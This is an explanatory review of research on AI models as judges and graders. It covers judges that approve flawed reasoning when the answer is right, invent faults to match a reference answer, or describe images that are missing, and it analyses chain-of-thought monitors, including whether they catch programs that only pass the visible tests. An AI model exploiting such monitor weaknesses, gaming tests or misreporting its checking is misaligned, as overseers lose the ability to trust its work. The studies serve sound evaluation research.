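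Other cases are harder to classify. In one problem, Jake is watching a 52-hour show, and the shuffled solution begins with 22 + 11 = 33, even though 22 and 11 only appear in later lines. GPT-5.4 calculated every value itself and found that they all matched. It called the student's order "somewhat scrambled", but concluded that there was no real logical flaw and gave full marks. Sun and colleagues present this as blind endorsement, but by their own definitions it looks more like forced rationalisation, because the judge noticed the odd order and excused it.

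Another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, assigned the labels for the whole study. When Sun and colleagues labelled 100 chains of thought by hand, they agreed with Haiku on the three behaviours in 75 cases, and on whether the judge had solved the problem first in 73. They labelled only 12 of the 100 as rationalisations, and Haiku identified nine of those. Haiku's labels are good enough to show that judges do rationalise flawed steps, but not to measure precisely how often. For closed models that hide their full chain of thought, Haiku saw only a summary, which could omit a rationalisation or make one sound more deliberate than it was.

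Both blind endorsement and forced rationalisation disappeared when the answer was wrong. This fits answer confirmation bias, but a model's written reasoning can differ from the computation that produces its verdict, so Sun and colleagues also examined the internals of four open models.

### What can a probe read from a judge?

A language model represents each token, which is a word or part of a word, as a long list of numbers. It recomputes the list at each of its layers. These numbers are called activations. A linear probe is a small separate classifier that tries to predict something from them. In this case the probe predicts whether the reasoning in a solution is sound:

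P(sound) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. To compute w · h, multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. Training leaves the judge unchanged and adjusts w and b until sound solutions get probabilities near 1 and flawed ones get probabilities near 0. If the probe also works on solutions outside its training set, the activations must contain information that correlates with soundness, whether or not the judge uses it.

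Sun and colleagues took the activations at the last token of the solution, just before the judge started writing. They divided the solutions into three groups: sound ones that the judge passed, flawed ones that it failed, and flawed ones that it passed. They trained the probe only on the first two groups. For GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the probe correctly classified 89% of new solutions from those two groups at its best layer. Its accuracy was below 50% on the flawed solutions that the judge had passed.

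Sun and colleagues conclude that a correct answer can corrupt the model's representation of bad reasoning. A simpler possibility is that the probe learned to predict the judge's upcoming verdict instead of the soundness of the reasoning. The training examples could not distinguish the two, because the judge would pass every sound solution and fail every flawed one. If so, the probe would necessarily fail on flawed solutions that the judge passed.

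As one check, Sun and colleagues included those solutions in the training and report that the new probe was still close to chance on them for GPT-oss-20B. But some results in their breakdown by type of flaw suggest otherwise. The breakdown compares how often GPT-oss-20B noticed each flaw with the accuracy of a probe trained on all three groups.

| Flaw | Noticed by GPT-oss-20B | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
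| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 97.3% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% | 66.4% |
| Missing reasoning | 41.1% | 56.9% |
| Shuffled reasoning | 22.8% | 84.0% |

If both columns cover the same solutions, the probe must have caught at least 79% of the shuffled solutions that the judge passed, which is far from chance. Sun and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that the model detects the disorder and then excuses it, as GPT-5.4 seemed to do with Jake's show. There is almost no gap for missing premises, so the model probably doesn't detect that they are missing at all. This plausibly explains why rationalisation and blind endorsement both occur, but it is hard to reconcile with the near-chance result for the fooled cases as a whole.

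The study also recorded the probe's output at ten points in the judge's reasoning, from 10% to 100% of the way through. For flawed solutions that the judge went on to pass, the estimated probability of soundness began near 0.5 and rose above 0.8 by the end. The judge seems to have started undecided and moved toward approval as it reasoned. By the last checkpoint, though, the judge has nearly reached its verdict, so a high reading there may reflect little more than the verdict itself.

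### Swapping the answer inside the model

Probes can find a correlation, but they can't show that the answer causes the verdict. To test for causation, Sun and colleagues used causal patching, which replaces some of a model's activations with those from another run and then continues the run.

They took flawed solutions that the judge had marked "correct" and made a copy of each, changing only the final answer, which they raised by one. If the original ended in 9, the copy ended in 10. They ran the judge on the copy and saved its activations at the answer tokens. Then they ran it on the original and substituted the saved activations at the same place. The text still ended in 9, but the judge processed that part as if it ended in 10. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that changed from "correct" to "incorrect".

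| Model | Answer changed in the text | Answer patched at all layers | Answer patched at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

Patching all layers had about the same effect as editing the answer in the text, except in GPT-oss-20B, where it was weaker. Patching only the layer where the probe worked best still changed 14% to 47% of verdicts. The flip rates did not differ significantly between the four kinds of flaw.

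This is strong evidence that the answer influenced the verdict, because everything else was the same. These judges were also instructed to fail invalid reasoning even when the final answer was right, so a judge that followed the instructions would have failed the solution before the patch.

The rise in rejections after patching is much weaker evidence that a wrong answer makes judges read the reasoning more carefully, because a judge that checks only the answer would correctly reject a patched solution. One solution simplified 7a³(3a² − a) − 8a(2a − 4) with a string of invented principles and no algebra, and GPT-oss-20B called it verbose but essentially correct. When a patch changed the leading term of the answer from 21a⁵ to 22a⁵, the model rejected the solution because the coefficient was wrong, and the quoted part of its reasoning includes no criticism of the empty argument. Sun and colleagues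 count this as strict rejection, so the increase doesn't mean that the judges had found the original flaws.

The problem also persists when a judge checks one step at a time. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model trained to score each step of a solution, caught 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with right ones. When the flaw was a missing step, it caught 49%. Each remaining step may be fine when read alone, which would make the gap easy to miss.

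All of this evidence comes from mathematics, and the work with probes and patches covers only open models. Sun and colleagues suspect that training on final answers is the underlying cause, but they did not test this.

### Telling the judge the right answer

Many evaluations give the judge a reference answer to treat as correct, but this made little difference to how well models found faulty steps in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested four models on three broad types of faulty step, with and without the correct answer. Eleven of the 12 comparisons showed no significant difference, and the twelfth showed a tiny improvement. The tests had 200 items for each type of fault, so they could have missed small effects, but any large benefit should have shown up.

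Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, found a large benefit that has little to do with reading the reasoning. They collected 237 solutions to 79 hard physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level problems. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the solutions, and nobody planted any errors. The lead author decided whether each answer was right and where the first false step was, using annotations from physicists and a separate debate between language models. The set had 130 sound solutions, 83 with a wrong answer, and 24 with a right answer but a false step.

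Eight judges looked for the first false step. Their average balanced accuracy was 0.637 without a reference answer and 0.796 with one. The share of flawed solutions in which they correctly identified that step rose by less, from 0.261 to 0.379.

Nearly all the improvement in detection came from solutions with wrong answers. With the reference, the judges flagged 95.1% of these, up from 65.3%. For the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step, the detection rate fell from 52.1% to 43.8%. That drop could be chance, but the reference did not appear to improve detection for these solutions, even though the prompt included a warning that a correct answer can follow a false step.

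A very simple rule shows how far comparing answers can go. Suppose a program flags every solution whose answer differs from the reference and never looks at the reasoning. It catches all 83 wrong answers, misses all 24 flawed solutions with right answers, and raises no false alarms:

balanced accuracy = (83/107 + 1) / 2 ≈ 0.888

No judge in the study scored that high without the reference; the best, Claude Fable 5, scored 0.844. Balanced accuracy alone would therefore rank the program above these judges, even though the program cannot read physics.

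The 24 solutions are too few to support precise conclusions, and the lead author had to settle the labels for 16 of them. In eight, the false step was in an exploratory passage or the solver later corrected it. Seven had errors in side remarks, and seven had slips in calculation that did not affect the result. The argument for the answer really failed in only two. In one of these, the question was whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The solver correctly answered "down", but argued from a fall in the amplitude, which is a different quantity. The frequency goes down because the mute adds mass.

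### Telling the judge the wrong answer

Because there were few such cases, Yeadon and colleagues kept each solution fixed and changed the reference answer. They tested seven of the judges this way. The prompt always described the reference answer as known to be correct, even when that answer was false.

For 82 solutions with wrong answers, the false reference was the solution's own wrong answer. The judges flagged 65.9 percentage points fewer of these solutions with the false reference than with the true one, and 39 points fewer than with no reference.

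Judges even passed solutions whose errors they had already found. In 177 cases, a judge working without a reference had identified the exact step where a physics solution went wrong. Judges passed only two of these same solutions when given the true reference, but 98 when the reference matched the wrong answer.

For 50 sound solutions, the false reference was a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. This raised the flagging rate by 58.0 percentage points. The judges flagged 199 solutions that they had passed with the true reference. In 165 of these cases (82.9%), they placed the error at a specific step in the reasoning, not at the conclusion.

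According to the study's labels, these faults do not exist, so they are hallucinated evidence against the solver. GPT 6 Astra supplied an equation for a student with the right answer, and the same tendency leads these judges to supply a mistake for a solver whose answer seems wrong. In both cases the judge appears to start from the answer and then report reasoning that matches it.

If a trustworthy source says that the answer is 12 and a solution arrives at 15, it is reasonable to infer that the solution contains an error, as Yeadon and colleagues accept. But this doesn't support the claim that the error is in step 4. The required output encouraged judges to name a step, because it asked for the number of the first false step, or null if there was none, and had no option for "there must be an error, but I can't find it". Judges might have invented fewer faults with that option. Some of the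 new flags could also mark real errors that the annotators missed, although the judges had passed the same solutions when the reference was true.

Stronger judges were just as easy to sway. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84.1% of the wrong-answer solutions without a reference, but 26.8% with a reference that matched the wrong answer. Claude Fable 5 dropped from 83.3% to 19.2%. Both dropped below the 36.6% that the most lenient judge flagged without a reference. DeepSeek V4 Flash was the least affected, but it flags almost everything, so it isn't useful as a judge.

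Reference answers can also be wrong by accident. While preparing the study, Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged 16 of the official answers incorrect or physically defective. A judge given one of these answers could approve bad reasoning that leads to it, or mark a sound step as false when a model gets the physics right.

The same risk applies to marking. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark 1,151 answers that GPT-3.5, not students, had written to school and textbook physics questions. On average, the models' combined mark differed from the human mark by 12.7% of the available marks when they had no solution to mark against, and by 8.3% when they had the official one. When the solution contained a deliberate error, such as a flipped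 sign or a number ten times too large, the difference rose to 31.6%. The prompt told the models to mark strictly against the solution, so they were partly doing as instructed. Even with the faulty solutions, they ranked good answers above bad ones fairly well, but a student with a correct answer could get almost no marks.

Judges sometimes disregard the reference answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, asked 13 models to mark short factual answers by whether they agreed with a supplied reference, then replaced the reference with a false one. Many judges rejected answers that matched the false reference. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement was an answer the judge already treated as correct.

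These results may be consistent with the physics results if a judge follows whichever answer it has more confidence in. A judge can probably answer a simple factual question correctly and keep that answer, but on a very hard physics problem it has less reason to prefer its own answer to the reference. GPT-5 was barely affected in Lee and colleagues' tests, losing at most 2.8 percentage points. But their task only required comparing two answers. In VAIR, where it had to judge the reasoning, the same model gave full marks to almost half of the flawed solutions.

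## What do judges say when the reasoning is blank or only summarised?

Some judges answer "cannot decide" when the step they are assessing is blank, but others often report an error in it. Similarly, models that read images frequently describe an image that is missing. Showing a judge more of the reasoning does not reliably solve the problem, because a fluent explanation can lead it to accept a wrong answer.

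### Verdicts on blank steps

The clearest evidence about blank steps comes from a study that produced them by accident. Xia and colleagues tested how a judge's verdict on one step of an agent's run changes when the judge can also read what happened afterwards. They took 30 runs from an existing benchmark and chose two steps from each, one labelled as an error and an earlier one labelled as correct. The judges had to say whether the step was incorrect or counterproductive, using only the text they received, and could abstain. The program that prepared the text had dropped every tool call, which left 26 of the 30 error steps and 27 of the 30 correct steps blank.

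Five judges each assessed every step twice, and Xia and colleagues counted a step as flagged for error only when the judge answered "yes" both times. When the text stopped at the judged step, the judge running on Claude Opus 5 flagged none of the blank steps. It answered "cannot decide" both times for all 26 blank error steps and at least once for each of the 27 blank correct steps. The other four judges flagged between 7 and 20 of the blank error steps and between 7 and 22 of the blank correct ones.

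These flags are not necessarily hallucinated evidence. If a customer asks for a refund and the agent's next step is empty, a judge could fairly call the silence counterproductive, because the text shows no action there. A judge that said the agent had looked up the wrong order would be inventing evidence, but a count of flags does not distinguish the two cases. The text did contain a clue that it was defective, since it still included the results of earlier tool calls without the calls themselves. But the judges had no way to report the defect, and their answers did not indicate that calls were missing.

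### Restoring the missing calls

Xia and colleagues then put the calls back throughout the text and ran the judges again. The table shows how many steps each judge flagged, out of 30 of each kind, when the text stopped at the judged step.

| Judge's model | Error steps, calls missing | Error steps, calls restored | Correct steps, calls missing | Correct steps, calls restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
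| Claude Opus 5 | 2 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 | 19 | 15 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 20 | 23 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 21 | 7 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 21 | 19 | 17 | 7 |

GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly better on the error steps when it had almost nothing to read. But with more to read, its false alarms on the correct steps fell from 23 to 7, and its balanced accuracy rose from 0.48, which is about chance, to 0.72.

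Claude Opus 5 gave the most defensible answers to the blank steps, yet its abstentions distorted the original experiment. To measure the effect of later messages, Xia and colleagues calculated

G = (F_E − P_E) − (F_C − P_C)

where F counts flags when the judge sees the full run, P counts flags when the text stops at the judged step, and E and C stand for error steps and correct steps. With the calls missing, G was (17 − 2) − (2 − 0) = 13 for Claude Opus 5, which suggests that later messages help a great deal. With the calls restored, it was (22 − 20) − (2 − 2) = 2. An abstention counted as no flag, so the judge appeared to miss errors that it had only declined to guess at. Of its 17 flags on error steps in the full runs, 14 concerned blank steps on which it had previously abstained.

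The experiment can't establish that Claude Opus 5 is better than the other models at recognising missing evidence, because the models ran under different conditions. Claude Opus 5 opened each text from a file in a fresh session. The other models ran later, without tools, and received the text in their prompts. The reasoning settings, the enforcement of the answer format and the software also differed. Any of these differences could have affected how readily a judge abstained, so the comparison is between whole configurations rather than models. All the runs also came from one pipeline.

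Allowing a judge to abstain does not ensure that it will. *Theoria* (2026), which proposes a system for checking informal reasoning, compared that system with a judge that could either certify an answer or abstain. The judge abstained on only 20% of 185 problems. Its abstentions were informative, since 44.4% of the answers it declined to certify were wrong, but 14 of the 148 answers it certified were also wrong.

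### A single word and an empty slot

Older models could infer far too much from very short text. In *Automated Evaluation of Classroom Instructional Support with LLMs and BoWs*, Whitehill and LoCasale-Crouch (2023) asked Llama 2 to assess automatic transcripts of what preschool teachers said to their pupils. The model judged each utterance separately against 11 indicators of good teaching, such as asking open-ended questions, giving information and using advanced language. Llama 2 answered "YES" for all 11 indicators when the whole utterance was "Yes".

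Whitehill and LoCasale-Crouch asked Llama 2 to explain its answer for one indicator, "perform self- and parallel talk" (describing aloud what the teacher or a child is doing). Its explanation described this phrase as a teaching strategy that could help children grow. The model had apparently treated the indicator's name as the teacher's words, and the actual utterance as an answer to the question.

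The prompt made this mistake easy. Its question was whether "the following sentence" met the indicator, but the indicator itself came next, in quotation marks, and the teacher's sentence was on the line below. The system instructions also required a yes-or-no answer. The model explained only one of the 11 verdicts, and did so in a separate run, so the same confusion is a plausible but untested explanation for the other ten.

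A judge can also fill a gap in an otherwise substantial answer. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) built answers from checklists of ten elements, omitting some elements and replacing others with a related statement or common misconception. In one worked example, the judge correctly rejected a replaced element but credited the answer with mentioning an expansion valve. That element had been omitted, and the answer never mentioned a valve. Another sentence did mention expansion, which may have led the judge to infer the valve. The other nine verdicts were right, so a high overall score would have hidden this error.

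### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

Missing images are a cleaner test than missing steps, because a model cannot work out a licence plate number from the question. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to models without any images. The questions covered 20 categories, including X-rays, handwriting, birds and circuit diagrams. The models were from 2025 and included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

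GPT-5 then checked each response for any mention of the missing image or sign of uncertainty. Asadi and colleagues counted responses with neither as mirages, and report that models produced them more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas plate as "BYR 3342" and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with anatomical details that fit its answer.

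The rate would also count a confident one-word answer, so it is not exactly the share of invented descriptions. But the examples show that the models often invented visual evidence, sometimes in ways that could do harm. When Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to make diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, none of which was provided, it named diseases much more often than it called the image normal. Its diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompt in this test falsely stated that there was one attachment, so the model had some reason to expect an image.

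An instruction to rely on evidence made the problem worse. When Asadi and colleagues added a common evaluation prompt that includes "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", most models produced mirages 90 to 100% of the time. The instruction presupposes that there is visual evidence, and the models seem to have accepted this, much as Lewis's listeners accept that Fred has children. Telling a judge to quote the reasoning could have a similar effect when the reasoning is blank, although this experiment didn't test that.

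Correct answers do not show that a model has seen an image. Across six benchmarks, four models kept on average 70 to 80% of their accuracy when they were given no images. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. It outscored radiologists on new questions by more than 10% on average. Its explanations described features of X-rays it could not see, and were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

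Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and that it should guess, and its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. They suggest that when a model answers as if it can see an image, it exploits patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when guessing openly. The instruction to guess could also have reduced GPT-5.1's effort, so the cause is uncertain.

*Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) found that models withheld answers even less often. It tested 28 models on 1,116 science questions with the images removed. The models reported that visual evidence was missing and withheld a concrete answer in only 9.2% of 31,248 responses. This criterion is stricter than the one in *Mirage*, since a response that mentioned the missing image and then guessed would not meet it. Some questions may have been answerable from the text alone, but accuracy fell by 14.5 percentage points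 on average without the images, so the models were often answering questions for which they needed them.

Asking a model whether it has enough information may not help much. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) gave models only the text or only the image, and asked whether the missing part would change their answer. In the most affected task, restoring it changed the answer for a median of 70.1% of inputs, but the models rarely predicted this. They were answering questions, not judging someone else's reasoning, but a judge that rates a summary as sufficient would need to make a similar prediction about the full text.

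### From internal computation to a polished explanation

Between a blank page and complete reasoning there are several kinds of partial view. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four levels of access to a model's reasoning:

| Level | What the judge can examine | How it may differ from the level before |
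|---|---|---|
| Internal computation | Activations and the causal pathways between them | This is the starting point |
| Raw trace | The reasoning text that the model wrote before answering | It may omit or misrepresent factors that drove the answer |
| Processed trace | A summary or filtered version of that text | It may lose doubts, abandoned attempts and corrections, and gain coherence or unsupported claims |
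| User-facing explanation | The account in the final answer or report | It may favour clarity, company policy or persuasion over fidelity |

Suppose a model solving the pens problem first takes $6 off the price of each pen, gets a negative price, and starts again. A summary might include only the steps of finding the total and subtracting the voucher. The explanation to the user might add the claim that the model "carefully checked how the voucher applies". A judge reading the summary could not tell whether the model had made and corrected a mistake. The explanation could lead a judge to credit the model with a check it never made.

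Li and colleagues ran experiments only on the first two levels, so the account of what summaries lose and add rests on argument rather than measurement. Their experiments show that access to a deeper level doesn't always reveal more. Probes on a model's activations could detect whether its trace contained steps such as identifying a security flaw, but a simple classifier applied to the text did about as well.

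A summary made from the trace alone can't contain more evidence about the model's reasoning than the trace does, but it can be more useful to a judge that handles long traces poorly. A judge's performance therefore depends on both what the text contains and how well the judge can use it.

### The information gap and the elicitation gap

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical version of part of this distinction. In the paper, a monitor is a judge that reads a prompt X and a chain of thought Z and predicts some property Y of the model's output O, such as whether a program solves the task or only passes the visible tests.

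They compare the monitor with an ideal one that reads the same text and makes the best possible prediction. If ε measures how far the real monitor's predictions are from the ideal ones, then

ε ≤ E[KL(π(O | X, Z) ‖ q(O | X, Z))] + E[KL(g(Y | X, O) ‖ v(Y | X, O))]

The first term is the information gap, where π stands for the true probabilities of the possible outputs after this chain of thought and q for the monitor's estimates of them. The second term is the elicitation gap, which Anwar and colleagues call elicitation error. In it, g is the true probability that an output has the property, and v is the monitor's estimate. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. E is the average over cases.

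A monitor with a large information gap wrongly predicts where the reasoning is heading. One with a large elicitation gap would misjudge the output even if it predicted that output exactly.

For example, suppose a chain of thought leads to a cheating program 90% of the time. A monitor estimates 60%, but would always recognise such a program. Its elicitation gap is zero, and its information gap is

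0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.4) ≈ 0.23

Anwar and colleagues prove that the accuracy loss is at most √(2ε), or about 0.67 here. The actual loss is zero, because both monitors would predict cheating. The formula is therefore more useful for separating two causes of error than for predicting how many errors a judge will make.

The "information gap" compares a real monitor with an ideal one that reads the same Z, so despite its name it does not measure what is missing from the text. Replacing a trace with a summary can make both monitors worse. In the experiment by Xia and colleagues, even an ideal judge could not have known for certain which calls were missing from the blank steps.

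Anwar and colleagues expect the elicitation gap to be the larger problem for current models. An experiment by Li and colleagues fits this view. They gave a jury of three OpenAI models some code, another model's analysis of its security, the final answer and a reference answer. The jury could read the output instead of having to predict it, but still labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Its labels for one model's analyses matched the human labels 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis correct would have matched them 53% of the time.

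One analysis contained the false claim that a hidden null character in a string would make a program reserve too little memory when copying it. In the C programming language, a null character marks the end of a string. The functions that measure and copy the string both stop there, so any text after it is never copied into the reserved memory. The jury unanimously accepted the analysis, although everything needed to refute it was available.

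A second human expert with the same materials agreed moderately with the original human labels, scoring 0.56 (chance is 0), while the jury scored about 0.15. When Li and colleagues required the jury to quote code for every condition of a security flaw, it went to the other extreme and called almost no analysis correct. The samples were small, with 54 to 59 analyses per model, but the results show that a judge can fail even when it has all the relevant material.

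### When visible reasoning makes a wrong answer persuasive

The reasoning can also mislead the judge. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked judges whether short answers to factual questions were correct, first without and then with the reasoning behind them. Judges had to output "certain" if sure the answer was right and "uncertain" otherwise.

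The table shows how often four judges were certain of wrong answers. Each percentage is the number of wrong answers a judge accepted divided by the number of wrong answers in the set.

| Judge | Answers by Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | Answers by Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | Answers by DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | Answers by DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
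| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

The weak judge, Qwen3-8B, accepted far more wrong answers when it saw reasoning from either Qwen3-8B or DeepSeek-V3.1. The three stronger judges resisted Qwen3-8B's reasoning but not DeepSeek's. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looked more plausible and better organised even when it was wrong.

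They also conclude that strong judges can use reasoning to improve their verdicts, but this is less clear. Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0% when it saw reasoning from Qwen3-8B. But most answers in this set were wrong, so a judge could gain accuracy just by becoming stricter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld approval from 44% of the right answers after seeing the reasoning, up from 9% without it, and its balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.74. DeepSeek-V3.1's balanced accuracy rose slightly, from 0.73 to 0.76.

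Some of this strictness may have been reasonable doubt, because "uncertain" covers both rejection and abstention. The judges also had to answer without first writing any reasoning of their own. Judges that reason before answering might behave differently.

To test the effect of fluency, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into reasoning from Qwen3-8B, such as a statement that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. GPT-4o's approval rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the sentences came at the beginning, but only to 39.2% when they came at the end. Making the sentences false had no consistent further effect. An irrelevant opening doesn't change the answer, though it might be a fair reason to doubt the solver. DeepSeek-V3.1 approved 1% of the answers with the irrelevant opening, although 44.8% were right.

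Plausible explanations also mislead newer judges. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges on answers to questions about images. When the judges saw a plausible explanation, they rejected wrong answers less often, by about 13 percentage points on average. Explanations written to persuade had no greater effect than ordinary ones. The average drop was 20 points for open models, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

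The study also included empty explanations, which gave no support for the answer. Judges accepted 10% of the answers they had previously called "definitely incorrect" when these came with an empty explanation, compared with 36 to 39% when the explanation was plausible. Extra text alone therefore does not explain the effect, and the judges do respond to what the explanation says.

Judges often check an argument using the writer's own assumptions, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) calls frame inheritance. In one set of puzzles, a solver had to work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid. When judges wrongly accepted a solution, 89 to 100% of the time they had adopted the solver's rule and rerun the solver's examples without testing the rule on the new grid. This looks careful, and each calculation may be right, but it can't detect a mistake in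 the rule.

Weaker judges may increasingly have to read the reasoning of stronger models. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) therefore argue in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that researchers should evaluate reasoning models partly by how their traces affect weaker models. The results from Tu and colleagues suggest that such an evaluation should test whether a trace helps the weaker model reject wrong answers or only makes it more likely to agree.

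### What traces and summaries do for people

People also read these traces and summaries, often in the same window as the answer. In *Explaining Too Much?* (2026), Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues had 559 people solve ten reasoning problems in the style of the American law school admission test. One group saw only a model's answer, another saw its full trace before the answer, and a third saw a summary alongside the answer. Participants with summaries performed about as well as those with the answer alone.

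*Explaining Too Much?* links people's overestimation of their own performance to how appealing they found the experience, not to how much they trusted the model. Fernandes and colleagues think that easily processed material may give people a mistaken sense of how well they are doing. They suggest asking users to reason through the problem themselves before showing them the model's reasoning.

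## How much do models read into a few words from a person?

Language models often read a lot into a few words. They have inferred that a teenager felt supported because friends sent kind messages, and invented homes and ambitions for people who had revealed only three facts about themselves. Results in grading are more mixed. Models tend to give weak essays higher marks than people do, but in one university course a model marked students down for skipping steps that the teaching assistants accepted.

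### Crediting an idea the student did not state

Xiaoming Zhai, who studies science education, uses the term "over-inferring" for when a model credits a student with understanding that a human teacher would not assume. In a University of Georgia article, he gives the example of students who mention an increase in temperature. The model infers that they know particles move faster when the temperature rises, which Zhai says a human reader could not tell from what they wrote. A student could mention the temperature while believing that heat makes each particle swell.

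*Unveiling Scoring Processes* (Wu, Saraf and colleagues, 2024) tested Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that is now very old, on grading answers to 12 middle-school science questions. For each question, Mixtral wrote an analytic rubric, which is a list of specific rules for judging an answer, and sorted 100 student answers into two or three levels of proficiency.

Wu, Saraf and colleagues compared Mixtral's rules with the experts' rules. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of Mixtral's rules that matched an expert rule with the share of expert rules that Mixtral reproduced. A score of 1 means the two rubrics match completely. Mixtral scored 0.66 when its prompt included the experts' rubrics for the other 11 questions. The score fell to 0.35 when the prompt also included up to five graded student answers.

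When Mixtral was given graded answers to learn from, it often wrote rules that only checked for keywords. One rule required that a student's model "shows the water molecules before and after heating", but didn't require the student to explain what heating does to them. A student could satisfy this rule without knowing anything about how the molecules move.

The keyword rules still worked almost as well as the expert ones. Mixtral's grades were right 34.8% of the time without an analytic rubric, 50.4% with the experts' rubrics and 48.4% with the keyword rubrics it had written after seeing graded answers. Wu, Saraf and colleagues suggest this is because students who use the right words have probably explained the idea correctly too. The rules would fail on students who have learned the vocabulary without understanding the idea, and an average over all students can easily hide these failures.

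Another of Mixtral's rules was physically correct but a poor test of a student's understanding. The experts' rule was that air particles inside a ball move faster when the ball gains heat. Mixtral wrote that they move slower at lower temperatures. A physicist would treat these as the same fact, but a child who can describe cooling may not know what happens when the ball is heated.

These results do not show how often Mixtral over-inferred. Wu, Saraf and colleagues found the shortcuts in the rubrics, not in the grading of individual answers, and the accuracy figures do not separate marks that were too high from marks that were too low. Mixtral was also a poor grader in general. Without a rubric, it did no better than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time on questions with three levels and half the time on those with two, because the sample had equal numbers of answers at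 each level.

### Generous marks for weak essays

Newer studies compare model and human marks directly. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) tested several GPT and Llama models without any special training. The models scored short or underdeveloped essays higher than human raters did, and scored longer essays with minor spelling or grammar mistakes lower. Their feedback generally matched their scores, with more praise for higher-scoring essays. It would be useful to know whether the models praised the short essays for things the writers had actually written.

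There are simpler explanations for the models' apparent generosity to short essays than that they filled in what the essays left out. For example, if people give too much credit for length, a model that gives less will seem generous by comparison.

Model scores can also bunch towards the middle of the scale, which has the same effect. According to *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), this compression leads models to misjudge the strongest and weakest writers. Suppose the average essay gets 3.5 out of 6, and a model halves every essay's distance from that average. The model then gives 2.5 to an essay that people score 1.5, and 4.5 to one they score 5.5. The weak essay gains a full point even if the model has read nothing into it.

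Bunching is also common when AI systems mark university essays. In a University of Cambridge study (2026), the systems overvalued the essays that people ranked lowest and undervalued those that people ranked highest. When human markers gave an essay 75, a solid first, every system gave it several points less on average, while an essay at 50 got several points more. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) cites an earlier study of psychology essays with the same result. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* reports the same pattern for 50 bioscience essays, including one on which the model and human marks differed by 40 out of 100.

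The Cambridge researchers also found that the systems gave higher marks for length, wide vocabulary and complex sentences. This seems to contradict the finding that models are generous to short essays, but the kind of writing may explain the difference. Undergraduate assignments usually have a word limit, so a few hundred extra words are weak evidence of quality, whereas a longer school essay often has more content. A model that gives moderate credit for length could therefore seem to give too much for undergraduate assignments and too little for school essays.

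Some models also give higher marks than people do on average, which bunching alone doesn't explain. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) compared human and model marks for 764 Estonian essays, marked out of 27. The human marks averaged 13.95, while those from a version of a GPT grader that the study calls "harsh" averaged 18.2.

All these studies treat the human mark as correct, and a total mark doesn't show what the marker thought the writer understood. The studies are good evidence that models are often lenient towards weak essays, but only weak evidence that over-inference is the reason.

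### Stricter than the teaching assistants

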